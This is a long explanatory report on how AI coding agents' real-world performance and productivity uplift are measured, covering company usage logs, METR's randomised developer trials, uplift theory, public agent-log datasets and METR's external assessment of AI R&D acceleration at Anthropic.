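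Anthropic says that sampling its chatbot conversations at random gives similar results to balancing the sample by user. The results are less likely to be similar for agents, because one user can run many at once. Even in the chatbot data, a little abusive traffic can distort the results for a small group. Anthropic left the Seychelles and Wyoming out of its geographic comparisons because much of their traffic in the week it sampled was abusive.

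The sampling period also affects which tasks appear in the data. In the June edition, Anthropic found that the personal share of conversations rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Comparing the invoice repair with other tax work from that week would therefore mean using a very unusual sample.

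Some records of use don't come from ordinary work. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions in its API sample came from security tests, and it can't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions instead leaves out some ordinary work, because it covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic says non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. That use could include agents that a script starts every night, which may do some of the longest work without human help.

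### How agents' work compares with the wider economy

Agent benchmarks have a similar bias toward software, so they don't fill the gaps in the deployment data. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the work done in 1,016 US occupations. A language model classified a sample of tasks from each benchmark and agreed with human annotators on about 90% of the tasks they checked.

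Most of the test tasks were in computing and mathematics, which employs 7.6% of US workers by Wang and colleagues' count (Anthropic puts it at 4%). They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management made up only 1.4% of the test tasks and legal work 0.3%. Together, the test sets covered only 56.5% of the categories of work in the classification.

Management tasks are also underrepresented in usage data. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude for other things, such as analysis or writing, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. Knowing who uses an agent therefore isn't enough to tell which parts of their job it can do.

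Wang and colleagues think that test developers favour fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to verify. Users have a similar reason to delegate software work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) notes that automatic checks, such as those for mathematical proofs, let people delegate without having to trust the agent. Anthropic likewise notes that users can run and test code before release, while work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort to check. In the earlier formula, K is smaller for software, so software tasks can be worth delegating at a lower chance of success.

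This shared bias makes each kind of evidence weaker confirmation of the other. If built tasks and logs both suggest that agents can complete ten-hour jobs, they may agree because both consist largely of software work with good tests. Their agreement would be weak evidence that agents can handle a ten-hour legal dispute.

### Following users and reweighting

Following the same people over time, as suggested earlier for Codex, removes the effect of newcomers, provided the company also counts those who leave. The comparison can still mislead, because they may give a better model harder tasks or get better at explaining what they want.

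Reweighting corrects for a sample that has too much of one kind of work. The analyst calculates the success rate for each kind and combines the rates using the shares in the work of interest:

reweighted success = sum over kinds of work of (share of all work × observed success rate)

Anthropic's study of scientists found that data analysis accounted for 48.1% of researchers' Claude Code sessions but an estimated 27.6% of their working time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). If the agent succeeded on 70% of data analysis and 50% of everything else, its success rate would be 59.6% across the sessions but 55.5% when reweighted by working time.

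Reweighting works only if the sessions within each kind of work are representative of that work. If researchers delegate their simplest analyses, the 70% is too high for data analysis in general. Reweighting can also make the result depend on very few sessions. If a kind of work takes up 20% of people's time but only 0.1% of 10,000 sessions, ten sessions will determine a fifth of the answer. Reweighting can't account for work that nobody delegates, because there are no sessions to reweight.

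Assumptions about missing tasks and developers can affect a trial's estimate more than its data do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts a METR trial for tasks and developers that may be missing from it, which raises the overall estimated speed-up from about 6% to 20%. The analysis deliberately uses values that favour a large speed-up, so the result shows how much the missing tasks and developers could matter. Its author doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

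### Recording the tasks that people keep

Many software teams already list their work in an issue tracker before anyone decides who will do it. If they also recorded which tasks went to an agent, analysts would know d. Recording why the other tasks didn't go to an agent would help analysts separate those that looked too hard from those that a company rule barred agents from doing.

The team could then give the agent a random sample of the tasks it had meant to keep. In the example, the old model received ten of the 40 tasks. Suppose the team tries it on ten of the other 30 and it completes two. That suggests a success rate of 20% on the tasks that people kept, so the overall estimate is

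0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

This is the true figure. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, since two successes out of ten are compatible with a rate from about 3% to 56%. The overall rate could then be between 17% and 57%. That range is about half as wide as the original 15% to 90%, and the team needed only ten more attempts to narrow it.

Someone would have to check those attempts, and the effort of checking may be why people didn't delegate the tasks in the first place. The team would also have to keep the agent away from live systems. A trial run on a copy of the code would be reasonable for most repairs, but it wouldn't work for a negotiation with a supplier because the negotiation can't be repeated.

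### Assigning models and tasks at random

A company can compare two models more directly by randomly assigning each delegated task to one of them without telling the user which. Suppose the team in the example delegates 30 tasks, expecting the new model to do them, and these include all 12 that the old model could do. The new model would succeed on 60% of its tasks and the old one on about 40%, revealing an improvement that the ordinary success rate concealed.

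An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 40% would require about 95 tasks per model, and a difference between 60% and 55% would require about 1,500. A popular agent could supply that many one-hour tasks quickly, but 40-hour tasks may be too rare. Users also mustn't be able to tell which model they have, for example by its speed, because they would then change what they ask for. Many would object to getting an older model after paying for the new one.

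Comparisons are easier to make without random assignment. METR is studying Claude Code conversations from April and May 2026, and Anthropic reports that the study's early results show newer models saving users significantly more time. This is plausible, but if people used the newer models for different tasks, part of the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models.

Randomly assigning models tells researchers only about the tasks that people delegate. To learn about the rest, they would have to randomly choose which tasks go to an agent, using a list that users wrote before they knew about the experiment. If users know about the experiment when they write the list, they can leave tasks off it, and the selection effect returns. This happened in a trial where 30% to 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

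Researchers could instead assign each person to use AI for all their tasks or for none. METR notes that this reduces bias from task selection but worsens bias from participant selection, since keen users may refuse to join if they could end up without AI. It also takes more participants to measure an effect of the same size. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would eliminate bias from task selection, but researchers would have to write the tasks themselves and would lose the variety of real use.

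## What do field trials with developers on their own repositories show?

Usage logs don't show how long work done with AI would have taken without it. METR has tried to measure AI's effect on completion time in two field trials with experienced open-source developers. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. In a larger trial that began in August 2025, tasks took somewhat less time with AI, but so many developers avoided working without it that METR considers the result unreliable.

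### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. When it wasn't allowed, they had to work without generative AI. Developers usually recorded their screens. When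 they finished a task, they submitted the code for review, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported how long they had spent.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, because METR had asked the developers to break up anything longer. The trial therefore provides no direct evidence about tasks that take days.

### Why METR randomised after the developers chose their tasks

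Developers listed their tasks before they knew when they could use AI, so the two groups of tasks differed only by chance. If they had known in advance, they might have saved the tasks that best suited AI for those times, making it seem more helpful than it was.

Listing the tasks first also avoids a problem with counting output. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) describes three company experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks when they had an AI assistant. Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise such counts without more work being done. A developer who submits one repair as three pull requests triples the count, but in METR's trial it would still be one task, and only the time it took would affect the result.

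METR estimated the effect with a regression, which in plain notation is

ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast time without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 for tasks on which the developer could use AI and 0 for the others. The percentage change in time is e^b − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a b of about 0.17. Logarithms give equal weight to equal percentage changes, so a rise from 30 to 36 minutes counts as much as a rise from 100 to 120. Including the forecast adjusts for how hard each task was. Without this adjustment, the average time was 34% longer with AI, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

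METR gives a confidence interval of +2% to +39%, so the slowdown could have been negligible or twice the estimate.

The method doesn't fully fix the amount of work in a task, since a request to improve error messages could mean changing three of them or thirty. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. They may have done more work, or the AI may have used more code to do the same work. Becker and colleagues asked developers whether AI had led them to expand their tasks, and those who said yes were slowed down less than the others. This suggests that bigger tasks weren't the main cause of the slowdown, although the evidence relies on the developers' own impressions.

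### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it even where it didn't help. They already knew their projects very well, and those projects were large and complex. The AI's output was unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older software.

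Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions in Cursor. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and wrote the code by hand. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew how to do. Becker and colleagues treat such comparisons between kinds of task as suggestive, because dividing 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves little data in each.

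One participant, the only active maintainer of jsdom (a program that reproduces much of a web browser), did 19 tasks in about 31 hours. The developer expected a performance problem to take 30 minutes, but it took more than four hours with AI. Estimates were also wrong for tasks without AI, such as a bug fix that took 6 minutes instead of 20. The agent often ignored the conventions of the surrounding code, so the developer had to keep checking its work and rewriting the instructions. The developer found that getting it to write dozens of similar tests felt like a game and was more fun than writing them by hand, but didn't think it was faster.

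Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, suspects that the developers were still learning. More than half had never used Cursor before. The only one with over 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, but one developer is too few to settle the question. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied that some earlier studies found speed-ups among developers with no more experience than these.

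Rush also pointed out that experience with AI can change how well people work without it. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes with or without AI. After a year of relying on an agent, the developer needs 75 minutes to do it by hand and still 60 with AI. A trial would then show that AI saves 20% of the time, even though the developer works no faster than before. As fewer developers regularly write code by hand, it becomes harder to say what AI should be compared with.

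### Developers believed they were faster

Before starting, developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, their later estimate implies 48 minutes with AI, but the measured effect implies 71 minutes. Experts who read a description of the trial were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

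The developers were wrong about whether AI would help, but they could tell which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time that tasks actually took, both with and without AI.

Developers in the early-2025 trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (71 ÷ 48), which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. According to Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling*, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. If the respondents overestimated by the same factor, they would really have been working about twice as fast. But they were different people with much better tools, so there is no particular reason to expect the same error. In a review of an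 Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) considered the company's staff survey weak evidence, partly because it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

### The late-2025 trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the trial that METR began in August 2025. Ten developers returned from the earlier trial and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, some of which were smaller and newer than those in the earlier trial. Developers again listed their tasks before randomisation, but METR paid them $50 an hour instead of $150.

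| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly worked faster with AI. The change from +19% to −18% is uncertain because the two intervals overlap and the second covers only ten of the original 16 developers. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but it bases this largely on conversations with participants and calls its data very weak evidence of how much has changed.

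The main problem was that more developers now declined to join or dropped out because they were unwilling to do half their tasks without AI. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If these developers benefit most from AI, the trial underestimates the average speed-up.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part also held back tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Leaving out a single such task can hide most of the benefit. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and about 19 with AI, a saving of 50%. METR's regression weights each task equally, so it would show a saving of about 24%. If the developer withholds the long task, both figures fall to 5%.

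The pay cut probably made both problems worse, because $50 an hour compensates developers less for the tedium of working without AI. It therefore also makes the measured speed-up too small and the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest, the ones they finished make work without AI look faster than it is, which again understates the benefit of AI.

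Running several agents at once can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something else during the 40 minutes it runs. The task would have taken 50 minutes by hand. AI appears to have made the task 20% slower if the developer reports the whole hour, and 60% faster if they report only the 20 minutes. The second figure is closer to the truth if the developer got useful work done in the meantime, but it leaves out any time lost switching between tasks.

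Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI. The trial understates the benefit of AI if they wrote more tests and documentation with it, but overstates the benefit if they accepted worse code.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. This is reasonable, since most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is, but the timing and quality problems could have the opposite effect. The argument also depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and their beliefs in the early-2025 trial were wrong. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, sees developers' preferences interfering with a trial as a sign of large uplift. This is some evidence, because people gave up paid work to avoid coding by hand. But they may also have refused the work because using AI is more pleasant, as the maintainer of jsdom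 found with repetitive tests.

### How much the effect varies

METR published the data, so others could look for differences between tasks and developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* divides the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI reduced the time taken by 12% on tasks where they had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. This suggests that AI helps more on the tasks that developers expect it to help with, which supports METR's concern about withheld tasks.

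It also suggests that developers were still too optimistic. Saving an hour on a two-hour task would be a 50% reduction, but the estimated reduction was 12% overall and at most 25% for any individual developer. None of these estimates has a margin of error, and the analyst chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, so they are only a rough guide.

### New designs and newer trials

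METR listed several ways to replace the failed design, including randomising developers instead of tasks and giving everyone the same task. Another option was to run shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to work without AI. METR also planned to study usage records, write better survey questions and continue testing agents on purpose-built tasks.

METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI fine-tuning program run as fast as possible. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

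Nobody had to work without AI, so the trial avoids the main cause of refusals. The eight hours counted only participants' active time, so running an agent in the background didn't distort the result. But the figure compares two models and doesn't show how much either improves on working alone. It also depends on the target. If progress slows as the program gets faster, Fable 5's advantage could be larger or smaller for an easier goal than the one Opus 4.6 users reached in eight hours. And a program's running time is unusually easy to measure, so the result may not apply to research where people disagree about what counts as progress.

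*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a company trial in which robotics developers worked on assigned tasks with and without an AI agent on two days. Developers using the agent didn't complete more tasks, finish faster or produce programs that worked better. The agent did worst on the tasks most similar to the researchers' earlier benchmark-like tests, although they had expected it to do best on those tasks. The researchers consider the developers' inexperience with agents a major factor. From the first day to the second, the AI-assisted code became more similar in quality and readability to code written without AI, but the difference in how well the code worked mostly remained.

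These two results are compatible, because a newer model can be much better than an older one and still be of little use to people who haven't learned to work with it or whose work it doesn't suit. Neither trial used participants' own tasks, so neither replaces the evidence METR had hoped to collect.

### Faster at which tasks?

Even in a perfect trial, researchers would have to specify which tasks they are measuring, because people change what they do once AI makes some work easier. METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people would have done without it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more they achieve in the same time.

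METR illustrates this with an engineer who works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't help with documents.

| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per day without AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

The old day's work takes 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 6, or 33%. The new day's work would take 12 hours without AI and takes 8 with it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12 ÷ 8, or 50%. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. This value rises from 4 to about 5.7, so the uplift in value is 41%.

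Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that under certain assumptions

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In the example, the engineer could use AI to do the old mix of work in six hours and spend the other two doing a third more of everything. That would raise the day's value by 33%, and the engineer would choose a different mix only if it were worth at least as much, so the gain is at least that large. Without AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours but chose the old mix. The old day must therefore be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, so the new day is worth at most 50% more.

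The gap between the uplift on old tasks and on new tasks widens quickly as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one with it, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. The gap is greatest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers who wrote the proof began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would once have taken months of work. The gain in value was modest despite the apparently enormous speed-up, because the researcher hadn't thought the apps worth the effort before.

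METR's survey shows a similar difference. According to Angels Den, the median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold increase in the value of their work. Both answers are self-reports, but they differ in the direction the theory predicts.

METR's trials probably measured something close to AI's uplift on tasks developers already did before AI, at least in late 2025, when developers withheld from the trials some of the work they would do only with AI. METR's transcript study found that AI saved staff time by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but it covered only tasks on which people had chosen to use AI. A small effect in a trial and a large factor in transcripts could therefore both be accurate for the same person. The increase in the value of that person's work would probably lie somewhere in between.

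The same reasoning casts doubt on some economic estimates. Tamkin and McCrory estimate a productivity gain of about 17% from Claude by combining an 80% time saving with the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly use it. This assumes the saving applies to all the work in each category. METR thinks it more likely that people bring Claude the jobs within a category that it speeds up most. A translator may save 80% of the time on a simple paragraph and nothing on a difficult contract. The estimate would then be too high, even if Claude does save 80% on the jobs that appear in the logs.

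Kwa tries to calculate the value of additional code directly. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the other half, the simplest version of Kwa's model gives a value uplift of √8, or about 2.8 times. But in METR's early-2025 trial, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor without making it do more, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to about 2.1 times. The 1.8 estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.6, and other METR staff disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

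Cunningham and Whitfill's inequality also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task. Suppose the engineer in METR's example believes that AI speeds up pull requests, but it actually makes each one take an hour and a quarter. The engineer moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests and now completes 2 documents and 4.8 pull requests. The time calculations give a loss of 11% on old tasks and 15% on new ones, but the value of the day's work falls by 23%, which is outside that range. Developers in the early-2025 trial also wrongly believed that AI sped them up, so the inequality may not have applied to them.

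### What uplift says about an agent working alone

By the earlier rule for when delegating saves time, even a capable agent can slow developers down. Suppose an agent can complete 80% of a developer's two-hour tasks without help. The developer spends 45 minutes explaining each task and an hour checking each result, then redoes the failed 20% by hand. The average time per task is 45 + 60 + 0.2 × 120 = 129 minutes, compared with 120 without AI, so a trial would show a 7.5% slowdown.

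Something similar may have happened in early 2025. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution on their own for tasks in several of the same repositories. But the agents usually left out documentation or important tests, or broke the project's style rules. A maintainer who insists on documentation, tests and correct style still has a lot to do. Later agents had a similar problem. According to a March 2026 summary in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers wouldn't accept about half of the agent solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified.

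An agent can also save developers time without being able to finish their tasks alone. Suppose it fails every two-hour task when it works alone, but always finds the right files and explains how they fit together, which saves the developer half an hour. Tasks would take 25% less time in a trial, but the agent would score zero if tested on its own.

Agents can provide more uplift on tasks where they succeed less often alone. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026, agents working alone inside the company succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. If monitoring took a researcher ten minutes a day, fully automating it would save at most ten minutes a day. A flawed draft of a difficult program could save several hours, even if the researcher had to correct it.

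Trials in which people work on one task at a time may also miss the main benefit of an agent that needs little supervision. The maintainer of jsdom thought the best approach would have been to write detailed instructions for all nine AI-allowed tasks, run them at the same time and review each one as it finished. If each task needed 40 minutes of the developer's attention and 80 minutes of agent time, doing all nine one after another would take 18 hours, while overlapping them would take little more than six. The measured uplift would be about three times as large with overlapping, even though the agent's ability would be the same.

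A trial could measure both uplift and autonomous ability by adding a third condition, in which an agent attempts a copy of each task with no help after developers have listed their tasks. Maintainers could review the results without knowing who had written them, and the human times would come from the tasks developers did without AI. Researchers could then estimate a time horizon for real tasks instead of ones built for testing, but only if developers were willing to include tasks they no longer want to do by hand.

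## Can outsiders check what the companies report?

Outside analysts could re-examine METR's late-2025 trial because METR published the data, but they can't re-examine Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage studies because the companies that sell the agents keep the logs. Outsiders can compare the published figures with smaller public collections of logs, or rely on an evaluator to whom the company has given access. So far, neither approach has confirmed a company's figures on how often its agents complete long tasks.

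### Who holds the logs

Each company sees only its own traffic, and many people use more than one agent. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs from 43 developers, of whom 37 used Claude Code and 22 used Codex, so 16 used both. If one of those 16 gives up on a repair in Claude Code and finishes it in Codex, Anthropic's logs contain only an abandoned session, and OpenAI's contain only a success that began with half-finished code.

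The company also decides what to measure and publish, and it has money at stake. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to go public in what could be the largest share offering ever. A company about to sell shares wants customers and investors to believe that its agents can do a lot.

But a company's commercial interest can also favour understatement. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI speeds up its research, which gives the company a reason to report a low figure. According to KSL, METR reviewed public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. This doesn't show that Anthropic understated it on purpose, but it does mean that readers can't correct for the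 conflict of interest by marking every figure down.

### The argument over OpenAI's Codex study

The companies say they release only totals mainly because customers' messages and code are confidential. Johnston and colleagues also published the prompt that sorts Codex users into developers, other workers and personal users. Outsiders can run that prompt on public logs to see what mistakes it makes. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's staff as unrepresentative.

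All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation. The paper discloses that two of them, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of the University of Pennsylvania, contributed as paid contractors.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* objects that every number in the paper comes from the company selling the product and that no third party has verified them. It adds that the paper has no data on whether agents improved the quality of the work or reduced the total time it took. Citing the technology site The Register, it says that testing and checking could use up the time people save on writing code. It also criticises the paper for not addressing whether OpenAI encourages its staff to use Codex.

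Johnston and colleagues list training and organisational support among the reasons for heavy use at OpenAI, so the complaint about encouragement is only partly fair. The complaint about quality is stronger, because the paper's measures don't show whether people get useful results.

The article also misreports one of OpenAI's figures. It says requests for tasks of eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold, but that was the rise in the share of users who sent at least one such request. As explained earlier, that share can rise simply because people send more requests. The critic therefore overstated OpenAI's claim, and there was no published series on requests that would have exposed the mistake.

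### Logs that anyone can read

Coding agents usually save a log on the developer's own computer, and some cloud services display their logs publicly. Researchers have used both to build collections that don't depend on Anthropic or OpenAI. Baumann and colleagues collect sessions for SWE-chat from developers who install a logging tool called Entire and publish the results. Zhu and colleagues gathered TraceLab from their own daily use of Claude Code and Codex. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, downloaded the logs that GitHub displays when its cloud agents work on public projects. (They call a session a "task" and a turn a "session"; the table uses this report's terms.)

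| | SWE-chat | TraceLab | AgentLogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 18,000 | 4,265 | 363,624 |
| Turns per session | About 13 | About 9 | 1.7 |
| Tool calls per turn | About 9 | About 11 | About 46 |
| Source | 707 repositories | 43 developers | 40,565 repositories |
| Text of prompts and actions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sessions whose work the developer discarded | Mostly missing | Included, but not identifiable | Included |

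Cloud agents take four to five times as many actions per turn as the mostly local agents in the other two collections. People who use a cloud agent typically assign it an issue and come back when it has finished, so they probably hand over more work at a time. The comparison is rough, because about 14% of the actions in AgentLogs only set up the environment or record progress.

Each sample is skewed differently. About 16% of SWE-chat sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool. TraceLab covers people who build and study computer systems. AgentLogs is limited to public projects with at least ten stars, and only 2.18% of those projects have used GitHub's cloud agents. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of its runs, and a quarter of the turns have no record of which model was used.

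SWE-chat is the most informative source on failure. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success scores. Most often, the user had stopped the agent before it produced anything useful, or the agent had done work unrelated to the request. Users also tended to interrupt just after the agent had finished a plan and before it changed any code. The step that ends planning makes up 0.1% of all tool calls, but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption.

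The collection changes quickly, which makes trends hard to interpret. Between the April and September 2026 releases, the share of agent-written lines that developers committed rose from 44.3% to 59.4%. Over the same period, the number of repositories more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The agents may have improved, or the new projects may have been easier for them.

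TraceLab is more useful for studying long tasks, although it doesn't show whether the work succeeded. The median session had one request and 25 tool calls, but one in a hundred had more than about 1,400 tool calls. At list prices, the median session cost $0.61, while the average was $9.70 because a few very long sessions dominate the total. The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute took up 85% of total tool-call time, so much of a long run can be spent waiting for a few slow commands.

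AgentLogs should eventually be the best of the three for comparing successful and failed work, because it includes both and links each session to the proposed code change. So far, Richards and colleagues have published only a description of the data. In it, they report that over two weeks in late 2025, 35,080 of 54,299 recorded turns were requests for code review, which are rare at any other time. An analyst who didn't notice this would mistake the spike for real growth in use. They suspect that GitHub briefly logged reviews as agent work, but only GitHub knows the real cause.

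Apart from that spike, daily turns rose to about 3,000 in early April 2026, then fell to about 840 by September. Codex use was growing rapidly in the first half of the year, so the fall is better evidence about one GitHub product than about coding agents in general.

All three collections are much smaller than the companies' own. Richards and colleagues note that Microsoft researchers have analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations but released only aggregate figures. Outsiders can still use public logs to check whether a company's results are badly out of line. As described earlier, turn lengths have roughly the same distribution in SWE-chat as in Anthropic's data, but SWE-chat's agents ask for clarification much less often. Because the users differ, this mismatch is a reason to question Anthropic's figure but doesn't show that it is wrong.

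### How researchers find agents' work in repositories

Logs are scarce, so many studies look for signs of agents in finished code. AIDev, a public dataset, collects pull requests that Codex, Copilot, Claude Code and other agents opened on GitHub, along with their comments and reviews. It includes rejected pull requests, so researchers can use it to study failure. But as Richards and colleagues point out, a rejected pull request doesn't show which files the agent read or whether it ran the tests. AIDev also misses any session that ended before the agent opened a pull request.

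Robbes and colleagues list the traces that identify an agent. Some are files in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md, which contains instructions for Claude Code. Others are the names of authors and co-authors on commits, branch names that begin with "codex/" or "copilot/", and labels that agents attach to their pull requests. Using these traces, they found that 15–20% of GitHub projects had adopted coding agents to some extent by late 2025.

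If the developer in the invoice example lets Claude Code commit the repair, the commit names Claude as a co-author by default, and outsiders can find it with a search. They can't see the agent's part if the developer turns that setting off or copies the change into a commit of their own, if the shop's code is private, or if the agent only explained the fault and the developer fixed it. Searching for CLAUDE.md files can also overcount the agent's work, because such a file shows that someone once set up the agent, not that it wrote any of the code.

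Different agents also leave different traces, so their totals aren't comparable. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues counted about 3.0 million matches for Claude Code and 4.4 million for Codex. One email address in commits accounted for 2.7 million of the Claude Code matches, so a single change to the tool's default settings could remove most of them without any change in use. Almost all the Codex matches came from 2.1 million branches and 2.3 million labels. Many of these probably belong to the same pull requests, so the total may count much of Codex's work twice.

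### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An evaluator with inside access can avoid these problems. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the staff had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with employees.

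METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It considered the estimate very uncertain and thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

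METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with wide uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic staff with the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

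Inside access raised METR's estimate of the acceleration. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7 times a few weeks earlier, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone with only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

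Readers can't retrace METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae reports that METR admitted the public must rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help other developers go faster.

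That is a plausible reason for hiding training methods, but hiding them means that if one careful reader suspects 1.3 times and another suspects 3 times, they can't settle their disagreement. METR's researchers weren't sure how to interpret the hidden evidence either.

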